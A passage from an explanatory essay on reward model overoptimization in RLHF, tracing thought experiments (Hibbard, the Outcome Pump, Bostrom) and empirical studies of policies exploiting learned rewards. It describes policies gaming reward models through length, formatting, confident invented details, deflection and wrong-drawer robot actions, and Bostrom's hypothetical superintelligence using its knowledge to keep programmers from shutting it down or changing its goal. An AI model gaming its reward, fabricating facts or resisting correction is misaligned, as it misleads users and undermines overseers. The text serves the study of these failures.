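Here the recognizer makes no mistake, because a person asked only whether the face was smiling might well say yes. But people wanted happiness, and a smile is only a sign of it. The same problem can arise in RLHF. If raters tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will reward confident mistakes. More comparisons from the same raters won't fix this, because they would reflect the same preference.

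The example is slightly unfair to Hibbard, who had written about happiness and not just smiles. But a machine that recognized happiness perfectly could still drug people, as Yudkowsky had pointed out in 2003.

Hibbard eventually accepted something close to this. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he admitted that his machine would maximize its reward by modifying humans to make them easier to satisfy. He still thought the smiley-face argument was wrong, but called it moot now that he had acknowledged the true error.

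He was right to treat these as separate problems. The worry about molecular smiley faces depends on how a network generalizes, which varies from network to network and may improve. Even with a perfect recognizer, the worry about modifying people remains if the machine has power over the people whose happiness it measures and uses that power to raise its reward. A chatbot has much less of this power than the machine in the thought experiment, though it can flatter a rater.

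### How the thought experiments specify a goal

Hibbard's machine gets its goal from examples. Two of the best-known thought experiments about literal-minded machines work differently.

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which uses a tiny time machine to keep resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner wants to save his elderly mother from a burning building. The device doesn't take English input, so he enters a photo of her head and shoulders, which the device matches to her body, and an instruction to make a reset less likely the farther she is from the center of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air, rapidly increasing her distance from the center.

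The owner had to turn his wish into a formula and left out nearly everything he cared about, including his mother's survival. The device received only this formula, never a spoken wish that it could misunderstand. He could add a rule against explosions, but then she might fall from a window and break her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that no safe wish is smaller than "an entire human morality".

The mathematics is surprisingly close to RLHF. The Outcome Pump changes the probability of each outcome according to

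P(outcome after resets) ∝ P(outcome) × (1 − reset probability).

If a fair coin has a reset probability of 99% for heads and 1% for tails, the odds become 99 to 1 in favor of tails. RLHF with a KL penalty favors a policy of the same form, a starting probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the score. In both cases, the steepness of that factor matters. If distance only slightly affected the reset probability, events would go much as they would have anyway, but if the effect were very large, strange outcomes that put the mother far away would dominate.

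The Outcome Pump even has a crude form of human feedback, an Emergency Regret Button. The pump almost certainly resets any outcome in which its owner presses the button, but in the story a burning beam kills him before he can reach it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom presents the second thought experiment in *Superintelligence* (2014). He uses "perverse instantiation" for cases where a superintelligence satisfies the criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the programmers who defined it. If the goal is "Make us smile", the superintelligence paralyzes people's facial muscles into constant smiles. If the programmers rule out interfering with those muscles directly, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If the goal is "Make us happy", it puts electrodes in people's pleasure centers.

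Bostrom states these goals in English but means them as labels for something written in code. He explains that programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so a programmer would have to define it, ultimately using mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers. Wolf-Brenner, in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, likewise takes the violated intention to be what the programmers meant when they wrote the code.

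Bostrom also considers the objection that a superintelligence would know this isn't what anyone meant. He agrees that it might, but its goal is to make people happy as the code defines happiness, not to do what the programmers meant. It would use its knowledge of what they meant mainly to keep them from shutting it down or changing its goal.

So in both thought experiments people specify the goal by hand, and poor language skills don't cause the disaster in either. Forecasters also considered learning. *Magical Categories* is largely about a learned goal, and Bostrom discussed having a machine work out what people would have wished if they had thought about it carefully and at length. A MIRI research agenda, quoted in Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), suggested that a system might learn human values in much the way it can learn to recognize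 cats in images, a task for which nobody can write a rule. Forecasters used hand-written goals to illustrate the problem and treated learning as a possible solution that nobody yet knew how to make safe.

### Barnett's argument and the replies

Barnett argued that language models should have changed some minds at MIRI. He distinguished between a machine that understands human values, a function people can use to find out how good an outcome is, and a machine that cares about maximizing that function. A machine might understand values and still lie about them or stay silent, and then its understanding would be of little use to anyone writing a goal.

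In his view, MIRI's writers had thought it would be hard both to produce the function and to make a machine care about it. He quoted a 2016 paper in which MIRI's Nate Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be difficult. He also cited a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called the scene "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and explained that Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about.

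By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 gave sensible answers to most ethical questions and usually did what people meant. Barnett therefore expected people would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as the function. He thought the model should judge as well as an ordinary person, and that it was unreasonable to demand more.

The replies mostly said that an AI's ability to understand human values had never been in doubt. Barnett quotes Soares as recalling that people had always expected an AI could read Wikipedia, observe some humans and work out what it needed to know about their values, and that the hard part was making it care. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* rejecting the idea that he or MIRI had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding human values. He wrote that the essay was about how complex human values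 are, which matters because someone has to get an AI to want them.

The older texts support the replies on this point. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that the AI might know what its programmers meant, and Yudkowsky told Hibbard in 2006 that a superintelligence could tell a smile from a molecular smiley face. But Barnett doesn't dispute this, and he says so in a note at the top of his post.

His point about specification is harder to dismiss. Bostrom's programmer has to define happiness in code without help from a machine that can already interpret the word. Language models provide that help well before superintelligence. Barnett quotes Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, as acknowledging that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted such good language abilities so early. That should count as real progress on specifying what we want, even for someone who thinks getting a machine to pursue it is harder.

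The resulting function may still be unsafe to maximize. Barnett's evidence is how GPT-4 answers the questions people normally ask it, while cases like molecular smiley faces would come up only if a powerful machine searched for high scores. Critics also point out that the function has to exist physically, perhaps as a computer program or a person with a button. A sufficiently powerful machine could tamper with the program or drug the person.

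A year later, Barnett restated his point more simply. He wrote that around 2015, many people concerned with AI safety expected a general AI to pursue an assigned goal rigidly, to its logical extreme, whereas language models tend to follow instructions as people intend them. This is a fair criticism of anyone who expected an AI to read an English request like a malicious genie. But a model that follows a request isn't being trained to maximize a score for that request, so its good behavior is only weak evidence of how a model would behave if it were.

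More relevantly, developers used learned rewards to train many of these models. The resulting assistants mostly do roughly what people mean, which is closer to what Hibbard expected than to a world of tiny mannequins. However, Yudkowsky had also predicted that a machine with a learned reward would appear to work correctly while it was weak, so good behavior from today's systems doesn't show which of them was right. Failures are better evidence, because if policies far short of superintelligence already find outputs that a reward model scores highly and people dislike, the problem with labeled examples isn't limited to superintelligent machines.

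## What happens when a policy is optimized hard against a reward model

Policies far short of superintelligence find such outputs. Stiennon and colleagues reported a clear case in 2020, with reward models that did well on ordinary tests.

### Accurate on ordinary summaries, wrong on optimized ones

The larger of their two main reward models had 6.7 billion parameters and was trained only on comparisons of Reddit summaries. On summaries of news articles, it still agreed with raters 66.5% of the time, almost as often as raters agreed with one another (66.9%). Its scores also depended on meaning. When the researchers reversed the roles of the people in a summary, it scored the original higher 97.2% of the time.

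In another test, raters made small edits to improve existing summaries. The reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

All of these summaries came from people or from models that had not been trained against the reward model. To test the effect of optimization, the researchers trained policies against an earlier, 1.3-billion-parameter version of the reward model, using progressively weaker KL penalties. Raters then compared the policies' summaries with those that Reddit users had written for their own posts.

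Light optimization produced summaries that raters liked better. With more optimization, the summaries fell increasingly short of what the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became anti-correlated with human preference. One of the most heavily optimized policies was 250 nats from its starting point, while the policies the researchers finally chose were only 14 to 18 nats away. The final reward models had more training data, so they might have stayed accurate under more optimization.

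### A coded metric under the same pressure

The same study directly compared a coded objective, ROUGE, with three learned reward models. The researchers ran best-of-n with each, using up to 2,048 summaries of each post, and asked people to judge the results. Judged quality peaked sooner with ROUGE than with any of the reward models, and at a much lower level.

ROUGE, which counts shared words, agreed with raters only about 57% of the time on summaries from models that had only imitated human examples. Most summaries from a model trained with human feedback were decent, and on these ROUGE's agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance, while the reward model's was 62%.

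The learned objectives therefore withstood more optimization than the coded one, though they also failed when optimized hard enough. The comparison was somewhat biased in their favor, because the reward models had learned from tens of thousands of choices by the same kind of raters who judged the outcome, and nobody had adjusted ROUGE to fit those raters. ROUGE is also only one coded objective, and a thorough set of unit tests might withstand much more optimization.

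### A large model in place of the raters

Tracing the rise and fall precisely takes far more human ratings than researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead replaced the raters with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and used its score as the gold reward.

In the experiment, a policy wrote two answers to each prompt, and the gold model scored both. The researchers always marked the higher-scoring answer as preferred, which gave them 100,000 synthetic comparisons. They kept 10% for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and checked the results with the gold model.

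*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture fully, so the gold model should be much larger than the proxies to imitate that gap.

Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that the starting policy's answers averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1. A gold score of 1 therefore means that an answer is one standard deviation better than the starting policy's average.

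### The shape of the curve

With both methods, the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose and then fell. The researchers described the gold score R with two short formulas, in which d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α reflects how quickly optimization improves the policy at first, and β reflects how strongly further optimization makes it worse. Both coefficients differ between the two methods.

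The gold score peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd.

The table gives a worked example with made-up coefficients: α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

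| KL distance | Gold score with best-of-n | Gold score with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 6.25 nats | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 25 nats | 0 | 1.39 |
| 55 nats | Out of reach | 1.48 (peak) |
| 403 nats | Out of reach | 0 |

In this example, best-of-n performs best with about 1,400 samples per prompt, and undoing all of its gains would take about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning isn't protected by such a large sample requirement.

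Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, a distance of about 6 nats. They then tested it with up to 60,000 samples, a distance of about 10 nats, and it predicted the new results well.

The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support because it was chosen after the full curves had been seen. It also can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope goes to infinity. Both formulas describe averages over many prompts, but on a single prompt the gold score can rise and fall repeatedly as n grows.

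Reinforcement learning used far more KL distance than best-of-n to get the same improvement. Stiennon and colleagues had also found that when the two methods reached the same average reward, raters judged the summaries about equally good, but the policy trained by reinforcement learning had a larger KL distance. A policy can change its wording in many ways that increase KL distance without affecting either score. KL distance is therefore useful for comparing runs of one method, but misleading for comparing different ones.

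The rise and fall is the 2022 finding that has held up best. It also appears in methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO. Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement learning formula to their results, replacing the gold score with the rate at which GPT-4 preferred a policy's summaries. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL distance. But a quadratic in d, which has the same general shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the evidence for a rise and fall is much stronger than the evidence for either exact formula.

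### Why the gold score falls

Goodhart's law covers several different problems. Gao and colleagues interpreted their curves using four categories of these problems that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant proposed in 2018.

Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary noise. Suppose the proxy score X̂ is the gold score X plus some unrelated noise Z. Someone who picks answers with a high X̂ gets answers that are partly good and partly lucky. If X and Z are independent and both follow a bell curve, the expected gold score of an answer with proxy score x̂ is

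E[X | X̂ = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The fraction at the end is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from real quality. If quality and noise have equal variance, the fraction is one half. With both averages at zero, an answer with a proxy score of 2 has an expected gold score of 1, so half of the apparent gain is real. If the noise has three times the variance of the quality, only a quarter is real.

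But the fraction is never negative, so under these assumptions a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. This kind of noise can explain why the gold score rises less than the proxy predicts, but not why it eventually drops.

Extremal Goodhart can explain the drop. It happens when optimization leads to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the patterns it learned no longer hold. Gao and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which longer answers are always better. A reward model trained on it may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even after the extra length stops helping. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) likewise write that strong optimization pushes a policy toward outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the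 score.

In causal Goodhart, a feature is correlated with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be longer, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. Gao and colleagues expected this to look much like noise in their data.

In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" describes its models as too weak to do this and warns that its formulas might break down for models that can. Policies in 2026 are far more capable than the paper's GPT-3 models, so the warning matters more now.

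Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline, and so most of β, to extremal Goodhart. This is plausible, but the experiment measured the size of the decline, not its cause. They acknowledge that a different kind of noise could also bend the curve. For instance, if a few answers get enormous scores by accident, most of the highest-scoring answers will be these accidents, and the gold score will drift back toward the average.

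### Larger reward models and more data

With larger proxies, gold scores were higher and declined more slowly. In reinforcement learning, the same α worked for every size of reward model, while β shrank smoothly as the models grew. A small change in β has a large effect there because the position of the peak depends exponentially on α/β. With the made-up coefficients from the table, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 55 nats to 403 and raises the best gold score from about 1.5 to 3.

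The benefit of size has held for newer kinds of reward model. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested language models that state which of two stories is better. A gold judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes on stories, labeled the data for smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers then trained policies with an online version of DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories and a small judge picks the better one.

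A policy with 4 billion parameters did better with larger judges when the judges gave only a verdict. Its best gold rating was 1,488 Elo points with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,549 with an 8-billion one and 1,719 with a 14-billion one. Enlarging a judge can therefore help even when it is already bigger than the policy. The pattern was less regular among judges that wrote out their reasoning first, and the 8-billion judge did slightly better than the 14-billion one.

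More data also helped in the 2022 experiments, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times didn't improve it at all. Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how α and β change with the amount of data.

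Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed a rule for the best achievable gold score. In their theory, the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the average gain over the starting policy is at most

σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL distance, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of the compared answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

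The formula reflects two separate limits. The limit that depends on K arises because the best of N random draws from a bell curve is about σ√(2 ln N) above average when N is large, and choosing it moves the policy roughly ln N nats from where it started. The limit that depends on M arises because picking the best answer requires information about the candidates, and M comparisons cover at most 2M answers. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise the bound and risks exploiting errors in the proxy.

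Even if every comparison were relevant, 300,000 of them would support only about 13 nats of useful optimization. That figure assumes a method that wastes no KL distance, so it doesn't give a stopping point for reinforcement learning.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. This peak grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Over the range tested, a 500-fold increase in comparisons raises √(ln M) by only 40%.

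For the smallest proxies, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80% for a curve based on √M and 57% for one based on M. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for slow growth. The researchers also simulated the ideal result of reinforcement learning by reweighting sampled answers and found the same pattern, but they didn't train any policies. More data still helps, as Gao and colleagues found, but each further improvement takes many times more data.

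### Policy size and the KL penalty

In 2022, Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not exploit a reward model faster than a smaller one. They compared only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy gained less from optimization, mainly because it started out better.

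In later work on DPO and similar methods, Rafailov and colleagues found that the smallest policy, with 1 billion parameters, moved furthest from its starting point and overoptimized almost immediately. This doesn't really contradict the 2022 result. In DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a small policy is also a small reward model, and small reward models overoptimized more in the 2022 experiments too.

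Raychev and colleagues found a pattern closer to the original worry. They trained policies of four sizes with a 4-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its reasoning. The largest policy, with 8 billion parameters, reached the highest peak but began to decline after about 130 training steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320, and the two smaller ones peaked near the end of the run, at around step 460. With a judge that gave only verdicts, larger policies did better. The peaks are measured in training steps rather than KL distance, so they can't be compared directly with the 2022 result. It remains an open question whether larger policies exploit a reward model more.

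The KL penalty is supposed to protect against overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty made the policy settle closer to that point, much as stopping training early would. At any given distance, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this might depend heavily on their training settings.

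Raychev and colleagues varied the corresponding setting in online DPO from 0.1 down to 0.002. The weakest constraint gave the best result, raising the highest gold rating from about 380 Elo points to more than 1,100. This fits the idea that a strong penalty stops a policy before it has made the available gains. But their KL measurements aren't precise enough to show whether the penalty does anything more than that, so the 2022 finding still hasn't been properly tested.

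### Accuracy is a poor guide

Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it agrees with people on a fixed set of comparisons. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on such a test would withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this. Newer studies suggest this doesn't hold in general, at least when reward models differ in more than size and data.

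Rafailov and colleagues found that, among DPO policies of the same size, there was no clear relationship between how accurately a policy's implied scores ranked answers and how good its summaries were. Raychev and colleagues found that judges that wrote out their reasoning were more accurate on the fixed test at every size, but judges that gave only a verdict trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. The average difference at the peak was 126 Elo points, enough to win about two-thirds of the time on the usual scale. The difference was statistically clear in five of the eight comparisons.

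Training a judge for longer could also make it less useful. One judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% partway through training to 82.3% by the end, but the policy trained with the earlier version was better.

Two judges can make equally few mistakes on a fixed test and still differ greatly in how easily a policy can find their mistakes. The test measures accuracy on answers that already exist, while a policy in training keeps producing new ones and moves toward those that the judge overrates. However, Raychev and colleagues trained their two kinds of judge by different methods, so the written reasoning may not explain the difference.

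### Repeating the cycle

Gao and colleagues kept each reward model fixed while the policy changed. They expected repeated rounds with new labels to reduce overoptimization but did not test this. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested it in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a small policy of 410 million parameters, proxy reward models of 70 or 160 million and a gold reward model of 7 billion.

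In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labeled them, and the researchers trained a new proxy and optimized a policy against it. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive gold score even at large distances. The gap between the proxy and gold scores had also narrowed a good deal, but some overoptimization remained, and most methods gained little after the third round.

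The details of the method made a large difference. Training each new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, and using only the newest comparisons worked less well. Averaging the old and new proxies was not significantly better than using the latest one alone, although combining them helped more when the proxies were larger. Larger proxies also did better throughout, as in 2022.

Restarting the policy from the original model in every round was the safest choice. When training instead continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, even though its reward model was learning from new labels. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds.

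Wang and colleagues are less optimistic about repeated rounds. They argue that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often converge on shared blind spots instead of removing them. The experiment by Wolf and colleagues can't rule this out, because the same gold model supplied the labels and measured success, so the results couldn't show whether a policy had exploited that model's errors.

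### What a gold model can't measure

Researchers can use a gold model to measure model error, the difference between a proxy's scores and the judgments it learned from. Because they treat the gold score as correct by definition, they can't use it to measure rater error, the difference between what raters choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Rater error would add a second source of overoptimization to the one they measured.

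Their synthetic labels were also cleaner than human ones, since the answer with the higher gold score was always labeled as better. But when Aouad and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with random errors in about a third of the labels, the peak still grew at the same slow rate with more data, though the results followed the curve a little less closely.

Errors shared by the gold model and the proxy are a more serious problem. The gold model and the proxies in the 2022 experiment were all built on GPT-3, and those of Raychev and colleagues all came from the Qwen3 family. If a policy exploits a mistake that both the gold model and the proxy make, both scores rise and the researchers count it as a real improvement. Raychev and colleagues found some reason to worry about this. In one of their settings, 94% of the stories from a policy at its highest gold rating began with the same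 line. The gold judge also clearly favored policies trained with verdict-only judges over those trained with the other kind, but a different language model preferred their stories in only 42 of 80 comparisons, just over half. Aouad and colleagues reduced the risk by using a gold model from the Llama family and proxies from Qwen3.

Stiennon and colleagues' study is the only one of these in which people judged heavily optimized outputs, and it covered a single task and an early reward model. If the gold models in the later studies share some of the proxies' mistakes, people would see quality begin to fall earlier than the published curves show.

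## The errors in reward models that policies exploit

A reward model can overrate answers for different reasons, and policies find those answers. The reward model may have learned to favor longer answers because better ones tended to be longer, or the policy may produce answers unlike any the raters saw. The raters can also be wrong. If many of them believe that Jacob Zuma is still South Africa's president, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will reward the wrong name.

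Rewarding length or gibberish is a model error, and rewarding the wrong name is a rater error. More comparisons from the same people help only with model error. The curves that Gao and colleagues measured also include only model error.

The distinction matters for literal-mindedness because a network that learned a crude rule instead of what people meant failed differently from one that learned exactly what people chose.

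### Length and confidence

Length is the best-documented misleading cue. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), the scores of a standard Bradley-Terry reward model correlated with answer length at 0.533, although its training data contained no explicit preference for long answers. A linear fit on length alone would therefore explain about 28% of the variation in the scores.

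Policies exploit reward models' preference for longer answers. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model whose average answer on a chat benchmark grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens during reinforcement learning. When the researchers rescaled the reward to discourage padding, answers averaged 1,178 tokens, and the model's benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

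Developers have known about length bias for years, and some now select training data to remove it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works on five reward models, most of them close to the best available. For each grade-school math problem, they prepared a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171, and a padded version of the correct answer of about 477. A reward model that scored only correctness would rate the short and the padded correct answers above the wrong one equally often.

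None of the five reward models reliably preferred correct answers regardless of length. The oldest couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones of similar length, but usually chose the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models were more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the correct one was long. A 477-word solution to a simple problem can reasonably lose points for its length, but it should still score higher than a wrong answer. The developers seem to have replaced a crude bias toward long answers with a crude bias against them.

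Reward models also favor confident wording. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers and left the rest unchanged. Hedging the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the one without the hedge, even though a warning makes a wrong answer less harmful.

### Two reward models, two bad habits

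In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether a policy picks up the same bad habits whatever reward model it trains against, or learns whatever that particular model overrates. They used Qwen and Llama language models of 1 to 2 billion parameters and trained one proxy reward model from each family. Two larger gold reward models provided the labels for both proxies, and their average score also served as the measure of quality. The researchers gave the Qwen proxy fewer comparisons so that both proxies reached the same accuracy on unseen pairs, 79.8%.

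The researchers then trained a Qwen policy and a Llama policy against each proxy, with three runs per combination and a KL penalty. They measured how much of the rise in the proxy score was empty:

unbacked share = 1 − (gain in gold score) / (gain in proxy score).

If the proxy score rises by 1 standard deviation and the gold score rises by 0.59, then 41% of the proxy gain is unbacked. The paper calls this unbacked reward "rent", after the economists' term for income that a firm gets by manipulating rules instead of producing anything.

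By the end of training, the unbacked share was between 41% and 66%. The gold score leveled off but never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak, which the researchers attribute to the KL penalty.

The researchers tested what the policies had learned by asking each one 300 factual questions and questions about 300 studies, laws, novels and other things that don't exist. One question asked for the key provisions of the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". An honest answer would be that the policy can't verify that such a law exists.

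| Policy | Proxy it trained against | Unbacked share | Invents details about nonexistent things | Leaves factual questions unanswered | Answers factual questions correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | – | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama | None yet | – | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 100% | 10% | 30% |
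| Llama | Llama | 66% | 30% | 98% | 2% |

Policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details almost every time. Those trained against the Llama proxy invented far fewer, but they mostly stopped answering even ordinary questions and typically explained how to look up the answer instead. Neither proxy could check facts. The Qwen proxy gave high scores to confident, specific claims, while the Llama proxy gave them to answers that looked diligent.

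The starting policies already invented details in 83% and 95% of cases, so training with the Qwen proxy mostly reinforced an existing behavior, eliminating most of the remaining cases where they didn't. The change under the Llama proxy is much larger and is better evidence that the reward model determines how often policies invent details.

The proxies' scores before training partly predicted whether the policies would learn to invent details. The Qwen proxy scored invented details 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty in the two starting policies' answers. The Llama proxy showed no such gap on the Qwen policy's answers. It scored invention 0.56 standard deviations higher on the Llama policy's answers, but training against it still made that policy invent much less. A policy can evidently find a third option, such as deflecting the question, that scores better than either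 of the two being compared.

Wang and colleagues also removed one feature at a time from finished answers and rescored them. Formatting such as headings and bullet points accounted for 35% of the unbacked reward when the Qwen policy trained against the Qwen proxy, but for at most 4% under the Llama proxy. By a separate estimate, length accounted for 14% to 30%. Its share was largest when the Qwen policy trained against the Llama proxy, and that policy's average answer grew from 218 to 847 tokens. Length and all the features they could remove by rule together explained at most about half of the unbacked reward, so a list of known surface cues would miss much of the problem.

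The formatting habit also appears in larger public models. In three series of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, formatting became 15 to 24 percentage points more common during preference training. It stayed flat in the final stage, which used verifiable rewards and no reward model.

This is all model error, because the gold models both supplied the labels and defined quality. More labels reduced it. With best-of-n sampling at n = 64, the average unbacked share fell from 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs to 17% for those trained on 80,000. The experiment can't show how much people would have liked the answers, although language-model judges from an unrelated family agreed with the gold score on about 86% of pairs.

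### The right movement, the wrong drawer

Reward model errors are easier to confirm in robotics, because a simulator can record what happened. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a learned model that takes eight video frames and a written instruction and estimates the chance that the robot succeeded.

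Before this training, the arm opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1%, it failed at the task but pulled the upper drawer further open. Training against Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by 1.6, the latter within the margin of error.

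The researchers then ran the policies on a physical arm, with 120 attempts for each kind of training:

| Training | Opens the middle drawer | Opens the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None against a reward | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

A developer could easily miss this. Task success went up, so a gold score that measured only success would not have shown a decline. Robometer's overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem either. Given a random success and a random failure from the starting policy, Robometer scored the success higher about 85% of the time, but most failures were attempts that made little progress, which are easy to recognize. Its accuracy fell to 54%, barely above chance, when the failure was a wrong-drawer attempt.

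The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, π(y) ∝ π0(y)·exp(r(y)/λ), explains why successes and wrong-drawer failures rise together. Suppose the arm starts with 17% successes, 14% wrong-drawer failures and 69% other failures. With made-up scores of 1.2, 1 and 0 for these outcomes and λ = 1, the best policy has 35% successes, 23% wrong-drawer failures and 42% other failures. Wrong-drawer failures increase even though the reward model correctly scores success highest, because they score far higher than the other failures.

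An outcome becomes more common if its score is above the average of the outcomes it can replace. Luo and colleagues tested this rule on a second task, in which the robot arm had to stack a particular cube while a decoy cube stood nearby. Before training, they used the rule to predict that Robometer would encourage stacking the decoy in one of three arrangements. The rate of stacking the decoy rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and didn't rise in the other two.

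The misleading cue here is movement that looks like progress. To check this, the researchers re-rendered the video with every object the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, so that pulling the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. Training on scores from the altered video raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by just 1.9. The raters aren't to blame, because anyone who read the instruction and watched the original video could have seen which drawer opened.

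### Summaries that end in "pls halp"

Long answers, bulleted lists and open drawers all appear in reward models' training data. Outputs get much stranger when optimization moves a policy far from anything in that data. Stiennon and colleagues published samples from their summarizer after it had moved 250 nats from its starting point.

The human-written summary of one Reddit post describes a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics. The overoptimized summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". For another post, about a landlord who hadn't fixed a fridge, the overoptimized summary includes "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair". Most of the published samples end in some version of "pls halp", and several mention a "reasonable compromise offer", whether the post is about a fridge, a roommate's rent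 or a password left on a work computer.

The researchers call these summaries long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, but say they still reflect the rough gist of the posts. The fridge summary, for example, is about a fridge. The policy was still summarizing, rather than producing random text that happened to score well. The score evidently still depended on the subject of the post, even after it had stopped tracking the quality of the summary.

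The plea for help probably began as a legitimate sign of a good summary. More than half of the posts came from a relationship forum, where people usually want advice, so a good summary often ends with a question. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by adding "What should I do?" to human-written summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, whose writers aren't asking for anything. Their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the pointless question higher about 66% of the time, while the 6.7-billion-parameter one did so only about 25% of the time. But the larger model was worse at penalizing repetition. It scored a post's title above the same title written twice only 58% of the time, compared with 85% for the smaller one.

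A cue like this can be nearly harmless in normal summaries, where a closing question adds only a few words. Under strong optimization, the policy repeats and distorts the cue until the summary is unlike anything the raters compared. The two kinds of model error therefore overlap, and it isn't always possible to tell which one caused a given failure.

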